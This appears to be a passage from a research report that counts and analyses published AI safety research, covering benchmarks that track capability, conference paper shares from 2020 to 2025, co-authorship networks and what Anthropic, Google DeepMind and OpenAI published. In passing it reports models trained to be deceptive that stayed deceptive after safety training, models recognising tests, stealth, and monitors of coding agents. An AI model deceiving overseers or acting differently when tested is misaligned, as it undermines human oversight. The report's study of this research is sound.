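Over 2020 to 2025 as a whole, however, the two totals are similar, at 2.8% for Roytburg and Miller and 3.1% for Silva and Oduro. This is a coincidence, because Roytburg and Miller used a wider definition but lacked the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences, and safety work peaked that year. Similar totals can therefore come from counts that include mostly different papers.

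### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A paper can meet a careful definition of safety research and still measure something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this for benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers score models. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. They use "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. Their method has three steps:

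1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as school mathematics and multiple-choice exams, and rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This gives a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If PC1 is the list of weights, the capability score of model i is (B · PC1)ᵢ. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
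3. They rescored each safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, then calculated the Spearman correlation between its scores and the capability scores. This correlation compares rankings. It is 100% if both put the models in the same order, 0% if the orders are unrelated, and −100% if one reverses the other.

The tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with general ability about as strongly is hard to distinguish from another ability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

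| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that a language-model judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
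| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability, and a test's subject was a poor guide to whether it would. On the bias benchmark BBQ, the correlation was −37.3% for questions with ambiguous context and 76.8% for questions whose context settles the answer. The benchmark's creators included the second kind only for comparison, but Google DeepMind and others have reported scores on it as safety results.

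A gain in accuracy can be mistaken for a gain in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, because of how calibration is scored. The Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, is the sum of calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, and another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

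These results are from 2024 and cover models such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, which are now far behind the frontier. The sample was also small, at 26 models. By a standard approximation that treats the models as independent, a correlation of 81% could be from about 60% to 90%, and one of 33% from about zero to above 60%. The correlations at the top of the table are therefore fairly secure, but those in the middle are uncertain.

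Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran a similar check on newer benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One of these, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' accuracy across safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on a test of general knowledge. For the share of safe records they recognised as safe, the correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models but 0.16 across twenty. R-Judge's official metric has a worse problem, because a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

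Other recent work mostly finds a looser link between capability and safety, and sometimes a negative one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, concludes that the two are only partly correlated, and that safety training reduced vulnerability more than scaling alone would predict. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary signs, in several benchmarks, that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. As a complementary check, *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes changing a model's simulated personality to see whether its safety score changes while its general knowledge score does not. If so, the benchmark probably measures something besides ability.

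A property that improves with capability can still be a safety property. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses harms fewer patients, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, but argue that scaling will improve such properties anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that scaling leaves unchanged or makes worse. A negative correlation with capability does not discredit a benchmark either. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that such benchmarks measure the potential for harm, so GPT-5 may rightly rank as less safe than GPT-2, which could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

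Whether to count a paper on truthfulness as safety research depends on the purpose of the count. It should be included if the aim is to measure how much research makes AI less harmful, but there is a reason to leave it out if the aim is to measure how much work goes beyond what companies would do anyway to sell a better product.

The difference could be large. Two of the subjects whose benchmarks tracked capability closely are training models to follow human preferences and supervising systems stronger than their supervisors. The classes that correspond to these two subjects contain 511 papers, or 23% of Silva and Oduro's narrow count. Not all of those papers rely on these benchmarks, so 23% is an upper limit for the two subjects.

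### Safety work under other names

Relabelling also removes papers from a count. Roytburg and Miller score each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords by the total number of safety and ethics keywords, and only papers that score 1 count as pure safety. An abstract whose only listed keywords are "red teaming" and "AI robustness" scores 1. Adding "trustworthy AI", which is on the ethics list, lowers the score to 0.67 and moves the paper to a mixed class, although the research is the same.

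The word "security" has a similar effect. Roytburg and Miller instructed their language model to exclude papers about protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats. The rule is reasonable, but a study of how attackers hijack chatbots could be counted or excluded depending on how its abstract describes the attack. Silva and Oduro count work on resisting malicious inputs as reliability if the system is a narrow image classifier and as safety if it is a large language model. A researcher who switches from image classifiers to language models enters the safety count with much the same methods, though in this case the research itself has partly changed.

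Grant proposals should be the best place to look for rewording, because a call for proposals names what it will fund. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one of three sources of safetywashing, along with companies' public relations and the habit of treating whatever safety teams publish as safety research. They describe a plausible incentive for each but give no figures for how often any of them happens. Officials can also create the opposite pressure by discouraging a word, as the US institute did in its 2025 instructions to research partners. This too is evidence of an incentive, but it doesn't establish what applicants did.

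There seems to be no published study of AI proposals that measures rewording in either direction. An analyst could do one by taking researchers who won grants both before and after a call changed its vocabulary, and comparing the methods, datasets and models in their proposals and the resulting papers.

### Correcting a count

A few precautions remove most of the error:

1. Fix the definition in writing before looking at any results, with rulings on borderline subjects such as bias in language models. Write a narrow version and a broad one.
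2. Apply both versions to old papers as well as new ones, with the same model and the same instructions. Older papers may study the same problem in different words.
3. Read a random sample of the rejected papers as well as the accepted ones, to estimate how many the search missed.
4. Report the results as a range, including the sampling error.

Suppose a conference published 1,000 papers in both 2022 and 2025, and a keyword search finds 50 safety papers from 2022 and 120 from 2025. The share appears to have risen from 5% to 12%. An analyst then reads all the papers the search found and one in five of the rest.

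| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers the search found | 50 | 120 |
| Of these, safety under the narrow definition | 30 | 60 |
| Of these, safety only under the broad definition | 10 | 35 |
| Of these, not safety | 10 | 25 |
| Narrow safety papers in the one-in-five sample of rejects | 4 | 2 |
| Broad-only safety papers in the same sample | 6 | 4 |
| Corrected narrow count | 30 + (5 × 4) = 50 | 60 + (5 × 2) = 70 |
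| Corrected broad count | 50 + 10 + (5 × 6) = 90 | 70 + 35 + (5 × 4) = 125 |

The narrow share rose from 5% to 7% and the broad share from 9% to 12.5%. Both grew by about 40%, while the keyword count grew by 140%. Much of the apparent growth came from more authors using the search terms. In 2022 the search found 30 of an estimated 50 narrow safety papers, and by 2025 it found 60 of 70.

The correction is itself uncertain because it multiplies a handful of papers by five. With 95% confidence intervals on the sampled rejects, the narrow share is about 4% to 8% in 2022 and about 6% to 10% in 2025. These ranges overlap, so the analyst should read more of the rejected papers before claiming any growth.

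Published figures give a rough range for safety's share of papers at the real conferences in 2025. The share was 6.4% when counting only papers where safety was a main concern, about 8% with papers that mentioned it as a side issue, roughly 11% with research on social harms at the machine-learning and language conferences, and about 12% when counting by keyword.

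## What AI conferences published, 2020–2025

The narrow count that gave safety 6.4% of conference papers in 2025 also covers earlier years, so safety's growth can be compared with the dates of events that might have caused it. Silva and Oduro searched ten conferences: four on machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) and three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). The machine-learning conferences published 76.5% of the 69,290 papers, and the ethics conferences 2.5%.

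A language model sorted the papers, leaving 2,182 on safety. The same process left 4,226 on ethics out of 5,202 candidates. The first stage kept doubtful cases, and the second also recorded each paper's subject, methods and any harm it mentioned.

The label for how central safety or ethics was to a paper remains the least reliable (κ = 0.46). Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when one answer dominates, is 0.79, but the label is still too unreliable for close comparisons between safety and ethics.

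| Year | Papers accepted | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, while the conferences grew by about a third. Ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, only slightly faster than the conferences grew, so their share stayed between 5% and 7%.

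In 2025 there were 69 more safety papers than ethics papers, too small a difference to be sure which topic had more. Safety's lead was much clearer at the machine-learning and language conferences, which published 1,255 safety papers (6.4%) and 836 ethics papers (4.2%).

Silva and Oduro say the share of ethics papers at the machine-learning and language conferences fell to 4.2%, but this is a fall from a recent peak, which the other published figures imply was around 4.5% in 2023 and 2024. The share was probably lower in 2020. The ethics conferences published 138 papers of any kind that year, so at least 180 of the year's 318 ethics papers appeared at the other conferences, where they made up at least 2.6% of the total. If about 85% of papers at the ethics conferences were ethics papers in 2020, as they were over the whole period, the share at the other conferences was about 3%.

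Ethics made up a larger share of research at the main technical conferences in 2025 than in 2020. This is some evidence against the distraction explanation, although ethics might have grown faster without the competition. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy rather than discrimination.

### What grew inside safety

The mix of subjects within safety changed as much as the total. The paper counts in this table are Silva and Oduro's percentages multiplied by their yearly totals.

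| Subject group | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 56%, or 19 papers | 33%, or about 420 |
| Attacks, defences, alignment training and safety testing | 18%, or 6 papers | 60%, or about 770 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 18%, or 6 papers | 1%, or about 8 |

The 2020 shares are unstable because they come from only 34 papers. Agent foundations "almost disappeared" as a proportion, in Silva and Oduro's words, but the number of papers hardly changed while output elsewhere grew rapidly. Interpretability also lost share, despite having more than twenty times as many papers. The labels for subject groups are fairly dependable, since the second model's agreement on them reached a kappa of 0.83.

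Silva and Oduro summarise the change as a move from understanding models to attacking or constraining them, but the group that reached 60% is broader than this suggests. A third of its papers over the six years are about alignment training, which teaches a model to follow people's preferences. Companies need this training to turn a raw language model into a usable chatbot, whatever they think about catastrophic risk. The largest subject in the group, with 422 papers, is red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model on purpose to find its failures.

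### The 28 papers on catastrophic risks

Of 2,182 safety papers, Silva and Oduro count only 28 (1.3%) that are mainly about the dangers dominating public arguments over AI catastrophe. Fourteen study scheming and deception, in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. Eleven evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. Two are about control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators, and one is about biological risk.

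The count is probably too low. It uses only each paper's main subject, so it misses an interpretability paper whose second subject is deception. It also leaves out workshops, preprints, company reports, and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which are a natural place to publish evaluations. The check with a second model covered only the seven broad subject groups, not the 19 subjects within them. But even if the true number were five times as high, these subjects would make up only about 6% of safety papers.

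A wider definition of catastrophic risk makes more difference. Adding agent foundations, the supervision of systems stronger than their supervisors, and experiments on deliberately misaligned models raises the total to 181 papers, or 8%. Adding interpretability as well would take it above 40%. Some researchers study model internals in the hope of catching a deceptive system, but others want to know how neural networks work, and abstracts often don't show which aim a paper has. Silva and Oduro found no mention of any kind of harm in 37% of the safety abstracts.

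By 2025, scheming, control and biological risk had not become substantial subjects in the main tracks of these conferences, although safety research as a whole had grown. Most of the growth was in work that a university group can do with a chat model and an automatic score. If talk of extinction had led academics to study the dangers it described, those three subjects should have grown too. Their lack of growth counts strongly against the claim that academics chose their topics because of catastrophic framing.

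The conference data don't rule out the weaker claim that risk framing raised the prestige and funding of anything called safety, and that academics then did the kinds of safety research their tools allowed. But the data can't be used to test this claim, because they don't include who paid for the work. It is also possible that companies and government institutes did most of the research on dangerous capabilities and published it elsewhere.

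### Silva and Oduro's own reading

Silva and Oduro study how AI safety is defined, a narrower subject than its growth. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's idea that Western thought treats the interests of one kind of person, the well-off white man, as those of all humanity. They argue that the definition of AI safety works in the same way, by deciding whose harm counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as bias. They wrote down three expectations, along with the results that would contradict each, and concluded that all three held.

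Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none mentions Black or African-diaspora communities. Of the 254 papers in either class that focus on race, only three describe the racial harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that toxicity filters and alignment training, both safety measures, harmed speakers of African American English, but their abstracts described this as an ethics problem.

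Part of this result follows from the definitions, as Silva and Oduro acknowledge. They classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They therefore rely on three measures that they consider independent of the class labels: how often safety papers mention race, the vocabulary used for racial harm, and where the papers appeared. The first isn't really independent, because a paper about a chatbot's racism would usually have been classified as ethics and so left out of the count. The other two are better. They show that the ethics conferences published 55% of race-focused papers and the machine-learning conferences only 12%. But the language conferences published a third of race-focused papers and only 21% of all papers, so race research was not excluded from technical venues in general.

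The definitions also affect how safety compares with ethics. Silva and Oduro count interpretability as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent information or reason, even in toy models. Without these interpretability papers, safety would have had about 840 papers at the machine-learning and language conferences in 2025, almost exactly as many as ethics. If most interpretability is considered ordinary science, then safety had caught up with ethics at those conferences but not overtaken it.

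### Two groups of co-authors

If the same people research both safety and ethics, a shift from one to the other is a change in what they work on, but if the two groups are separate, it depends much more on who enters the field. Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the groups are by building a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed from the keywords in the author's papers.

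Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of links join authors of the same kind. The figure is 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. Since the overall figure is higher than both, it apparently either leaves out links to mixed authors or counts two mixed authors as alike. Mixed authors are 51% of the network, so Roytburg and Miller are wrong to say the 83.1% means that four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

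A small number of people also connect the two sides, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels without changing the network, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from how these researchers write papers together, with a few prolific authors at the centre, and has little to do with the divide.

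The clearest sign of a divide is that 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs were connected by a chain of five links or fewer, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But the share was even lower among pairs of ethics authors, at 15.0%, while among pairs of safety authors it was 23.6%. At seven links, the gap between cross-group and within-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

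The two communities are somewhat separate, but half of the people who publish repeatedly work in both, at least as the keywords define them. Roytburg and Miller think separate conferences, funding and departments sustain the divide, though they did not measure these effects. They also pooled all six years into one network, so their results cannot show whether the events of 2023 widened the gap.

### Chat models or the 2023 summit

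Silva and Oduro say that the jump in 2024 is consistent with accounts that date the institutional rise of safety to 2023. They also attribute the change in subjects to the spread of chat models. The timing test can partly separate these explanations if it allows for the delay between submission and publication.

AAAI and ICLR take submissions in the late summer and early autumn of the year before the conference. ICML and ACL usually close in January or February, NeurIPS in May, and EMNLP around June. The deadlines for the 2023 AAAI and ICLR conferences therefore fell before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and those for ICML and ACL about two months after it. These four conferences accepted 58% of the papers published in 2023, and most of those papers were submitted too early to respond to ChatGPT. For nearly all 2024 papers, ChatGPT had been available for at least eight months before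 the deadline. If chat models were the cause, we would expect a jump in 2024.

The Bletchley summit explains the 2024 papers less well. It took place in November 2023, after the submission deadlines for AAAI and ICLR 2024, which accepted a third of that year's papers. A project prompted by the summit could have been ready for NeurIPS or EMNLP, but only a quick one could have been ready for ICML or ACL.

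If safety had kept its 2023 share, there would have been about 216 safety papers in 2024 instead of 580. For NeurIPS and EMNLP alone to account for the difference, about 8% of their papers would have had to be on safety, which is higher than the share across all ten conferences a year later. Even counting ICML and ACL, the summit would have had to change people's research plans very quickly.

The open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction are harder to rule out as influences, because both came out in spring 2023, early enough to affect papers for every 2024 conference. The papers' subjects help here, because red-teaming and alignment training need a capable language model. Agent foundations, which can be studied without one, was the safety research closest to the older worries about superintelligence. A letter about those worries might have been expected to increase the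 number of agent foundations papers, but there were still only a handful.

A separate keyword count, in Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*, also points towards chat models. It covers papers on responsible AI at six of the ten conferences. Papers on security and safety rose from 276 in 2023 to 521 in 2024, and those on fairness and bias rose from 212 to 408. A summit that emphasised risks at the frontier of AI is unlikely to have made work on fairness nearly double. Chat models are a more likely cause, since they gave researchers in both areas something new to test.

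The figures for single conferences are too erratic to add much. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) reported that responsible AI's share of papers in 2024 fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. If the summit had been the main cause, NeurIPS, with its later deadline, should have gained more than ICML. But such large, opposite swings may come from the keywords or from how each conference's papers were collected.

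Keyword counts also cast doubt on how much the overall share of safety papers rose. Dividing Stanford HAI's count by Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six conferences gives security and safety about 3.1% of papers in 2020, 4.4% in 2024 and 4.0% in 2025. Using a broad list of terms, Chalkidis and Søgaard found a modest rise, from about 9% in 2022 to 12% in 2025. Over the same period, papers on generative AI rose from about 15% of their total to about 50%. Much of the steep rise in the narrow count may therefore come from researchers who moved from older systems to chat models, which brought their papers into the count.

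If narrow safety research had only kept pace with generative AI, its share would have risen about 3.3 times between 2022 and 2025. It rose about nine times from its average for 2021 and 2022, so the growth of generative AI leaves roughly a two- to threefold increase unexplained. Framing could account for some of this, but so could better tools, since open models and automatic scoring made safety experiments easier to run. Industry's influence is another possible cause. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that academics now largely follow companies' lead on generative AI, though they say their list of causes rests heavily on their own perception.

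## What the leading AI companies published on safety

Conference papers are a poor guide to what AI companies research, because company staff write few of them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count on the web forum LessWrong, found 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 that three machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. Google DeepMind researchers worked on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, so the three companies contributed to at most a tenth of them. Outsiders led most of Google DeepMind's papers, and only 42 count as its own.

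Safety's share of papers at these conferences is still rising, from 6.1% in 2025 to 8.3% at the two held by mid-2026. Most of the new papers come from researchers with no visible link to the safety organisations and funders included in the count. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 from 2026 that could be checked.

Companies publish much of their work on their websites and on preprint servers, which host papers without peer review. Several studies have counted these publications.

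### Eighty papers from three companies

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They searched the companies' websites by hand, and searched a preprint server for papers with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the three. They kept technical work that could make large-scale misuse or accidents less likely, and assigned each paper to the approach that fitted it best. They also judged what a company would gain from each approach, and the last column summarizes their view of the gain to its products.

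| Approach | Papers | Share | Gain to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Much more helpful chatbots |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirect, through better understanding of models |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Some lessons for making models more capable |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Negative, if it limits what a system can do |
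| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | More reliable answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | None soon |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | None, except wider use |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Little |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Better cooperation between AI agents |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | None, except wider use |

Enhancing human feedback covers alignment training and ways to continue it when people can no longer judge a model's answers well. Unlearning removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A model organism is a simple AI system that researchers give a dangerous trait, such as deceptiveness, so they can study it, much as biologists study mice.

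An earlier version of the study had 61 papers, in eight approaches, and three empty categories. Errors in the code had dropped relevant papers from the preprint search. The corrected version of September 2024 added 19 papers and left two categories empty. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a web page by IAPS, the think tank that published the study, still gives the old figures. One sentence in the corrected version also seems not to have been updated. It credits Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, but the table now lists 19 interpretability papers.

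The data may contain other errors. Arthur Conmy scanned the part he knew and assumed that all of it was "fairly noisy", in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post that shared the study. A few mistakes would not change which four approaches are the largest, but correcting a single misfiled paper could change the order of the others or add a paper to an empty category.

The study can't show whether companies neglected present harms, because its definition leaves out most research on them. For example, researchers first studied unlearning as a way to protect privacy by deleting one person's data from a trained model, and companies have published papers on this use. Delaney and colleagues counted only unlearning papers on removing knowledge that could enable large-scale harm, such as how to design a biological weapon.

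### Companies compared with universities

Strauss and colleagues used a wider definition of safety that includes bias, privacy and harms after release. Of the 1,178 safety and reliability papers in their sample, 383 had company authors and the other 795 had university authors. Strauss and colleagues split credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors. By this measure, about one in six of the companies' generative AI papers concerned safety and reliability (255 of 1,527), compared with one in eight at the universities (438 of 3,578).

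The companies devoted a larger share of their published research to safety than the universities did, but covered a narrower range of subjects. Most of their safety research was on alignment or on testing and evaluation, and both areas grew quickly. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities. Google DeepMind published 969 of the 1,527 company papers, while OpenAI published 64 and Anthropic 62, so the company totals mostly reflect Google DeepMind's output.

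The best-known finding is that only 4% of company papers deal with high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. That is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers, and it comes from a keyword search of titles and abstracts. The university figure is 6%. The table gives the largest subjects and their share of each group's generative AI papers.

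| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |

The companies published relatively more than the universities on only one of these subjects, factual and coding errors, the problem that most obviously makes a product worse. Without that subject, the company figure falls to about 3% and the university figure to about 5%. This is some of the best evidence that commercial interest affects what companies study.

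But universities, which have no chatbot to protect, also published very little on these subjects. On persuasion, flattery and addiction, their share was no higher than the companies'. Most of the neglect therefore probably has a cause that affects both groups, possibly ease of measurement or access to data. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies hold the logs showing how people use their products, and that such logs could expose a company to lawsuits. If companies withhold the logs for that reason, commercial interest limits university research too.

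The timing test is not much help here. Strauss and colleagues found no paper on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, but their data end in March 2025. That was only months after families first sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, so companies had little time to publish research in response. Similar suits against OpenAI and Google have multiplied since, and there seems to be no later count of company papers on present harms.

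### Counts up to May 2026

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers a longer period but uses much thinner data. Its sample is 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index since 2023. It used a language model to estimate from each title whether the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. The estimated share of safety work fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind.

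The fall at Anthropic surprised the study's author, given the company's reputation, but the method could easily have produced it. Titles often don't reveal the subject. *Putting up Bumpers*, for example, is an Anthropic researcher's plan for aligning AI systems. The study also seems to have missed a separate blog where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work. The share depends on everything else a company publishes, so announcements about coding tools would lower it even if safety research were growing. Companies also publish little of their research on making models more capable, so counting public posts can't measure how they split their effort between safety and capabilities.

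The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on their safety practices, has the newest figures. It lists papers that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment, and leaves out papers on factual errors.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
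| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The institute found four papers from the Chinese company Alibaba and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, compiled the list up to July 2025, and the institute's staff extended it. Any change after that date may therefore be partly due to different people choosing the papers.

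Anthropic published nearly twice as many safety papers in 2025 as in 2024, but the title-based study found that safety fell as a share of Anthropic's posts. Both can be true if the number of other posts grew even faster.

### What the companies publish on each kind of risk

Companies publish many reports on misuse that are not research papers. OpenAI regularly describes malicious uses of its models that it has stopped. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people had used its model Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns.

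AI companies increasingly treat misalignment as a practical problem in their own operations. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has described monitoring its staff's coding agents with a second model, which reads the agents' reasoning and actions and raises an alert if they may conflict with the user's intent. Meta added loss of control to its risk framework. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it would work on more practical problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

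In an April 2025 plan for technical research on artificial general intelligence, Google DeepMind's safety team named four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and chose to concentrate on the first two. Many present harms would fall under the other two.

The companies have published less on present harms. Anthropic's Clio tool analyses conversations with Claude while protecting users' privacy, but Strauss and colleagues note that it covers only people who use Anthropic's own app, not business customers who build products on the model. The institute's reviewers praised Google DeepMind's watermarks for AI-generated content.

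### What publications leave out

None of these studies counts system cards, the documents that companies release with a new model to describe its tests. This probably lowers the count for misuse in particular, because system cards report many of the tests of whether a model can help with weapons and cyberattacks.

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why companies leave some research unpublished. Safety research can make a model more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. It may also help foreign governments, and writing a paper takes time. A paper on how to defend a model against attackers may also help the attackers, whereas most interpretability results are harmless to publish. Interpretability's 24% is therefore probably higher than its share of the companies' actual safety effort, and robustness's 13% is probably lower.

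Routine safety work may produce almost no papers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their database, although companies use both in their products every day. They interpret this as a gap in research, but it could equally be a gap in publication, and their data don't show which.

Companies also pay for research that others publish. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute set up for independent research on misalignment. In a count by author, the resulting papers would be listed under the universities or non-profits that wrote them.

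Staff numbers would avoid some of these problems. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) used a rough staffing estimate to suggest that everyone working on making the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. But a headcount still requires a definition of safety staff. An engineer who trains a chatbot to follow instructions could count as safety or product staff, and this kind of work is the largest category in the study of the 80 papers.

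### Why the companies chose these subjects

The commercial explanation fits the largest category best. Researchers first developed training on human feedback as a safety technique and published it in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, so commercial value can't be the whole reason the work began. But it explains well why companies expanded it. Delaney and colleagues add two other incentives, reputation and regulation. Offensive chatbots embarrass a company, and regulators increasingly ask for safety evaluations. The same incentives might lead companies to avoid some subjects. If a company builds a deceptive model to study it, the results could frighten the public and later help prove in court that the company knew about a danger.

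Incentives match paper counts less closely further down the table. Honest AI would be valuable to any company, yet it had only three papers, perhaps because the methods were immature. Interpretability had the second most papers, although its benefits were uncertain. Delaney and colleagues inferred the incentives from published literature and had no evidence of how companies made decisions, so a match between incentives and paper counts is only weak evidence that incentives shaped the research.

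Their forecasts are a better test because they made them in advance. Based on commercial incentives alone, they expected companies to do more work on control and to avoid model organisms, though they thought Anthropic might be an exception. By mid-2026, staff at all three companies were mentoring outside researchers on both subjects through MATS, a training programme for people entering the field. Mentoring takes few resources and doesn't show how much the companies spent on either subject. Still, the forecast for control looks right and the one for model organisms looks too pessimistic, which suggests that commercial incentives were not the only influence.

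Beliefs about catastrophic risk could be the missing cause. All three companies were founded partly to reduce large-scale AI risks, and Anthropic's 2023 statement of its views listed interpretability first among six lines of research. Anthropic had put its reasons in writing before most of the later work, and it produced most of the interpretability papers in the early count. Strauss and colleagues think beliefs about existential risk shaped research across the industry, and later in universities, because people who held them saw the model itself as the source of danger.

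However, long-held beliefs don't explain sudden changes well. OpenAI published two safety papers in 2023 and twelve in 2024. It had set up a team to align superhuman AI in 2023 and disbanded it in 2024, so the rise may reflect that team's work more than any change in the company's beliefs.

Companies also weakened their promises to stop development. Google DeepMind's first framework said that it "would put on hold" development in some circumstances, the second said only that it might, and the third dropped the commitment. In 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. If growing fear of catastrophe had mainly driven these companies, their promises should have become stricter. Commercial interest predicts what happened, because publishing a safety paper costs far less than delaying a product. Anthropic's explanation was that pausing alone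 could be counterproductive if its competitors carried on. Someone who sincerely feared catastrophe could also hold that view.

Competitive secrecy is a better explanation for companies publishing fewer papers than for their papers changing subject. Strauss and colleagues found that companies and universities published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was slowing its research releases to keep its competitive edge. But the number of papers also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no such reason for secrecy, while the main AI conferences grew by about a third, so the database probably exaggerates the fall. In the Future of Life Institute's list, Google DeepMind's safety papers fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, which is consistent with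 secrecy. It then published seven in the first five months of 2026, about three more than at its 2025 rate, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

Most of the companies' safety research came before the new evidence of misbehaving models, so that evidence cannot explain most of it. In September 2024, Delaney and colleagues wrote that there were still few real-world examples of AI systems seeking power. By then the companies had been studying alignment for years. Anthropic had also trained models to be deceptive, before it had evidence of the problem in ordinary models, and found that they generally stayed deceptive after safety training.

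Evidence more plausibly explains what happened after 2024. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were recognising tests more often. Two months later, Google DeepMind moved models' stealth and awareness of their own situation from an exploratory section of its framework to a formal level that it tracks.

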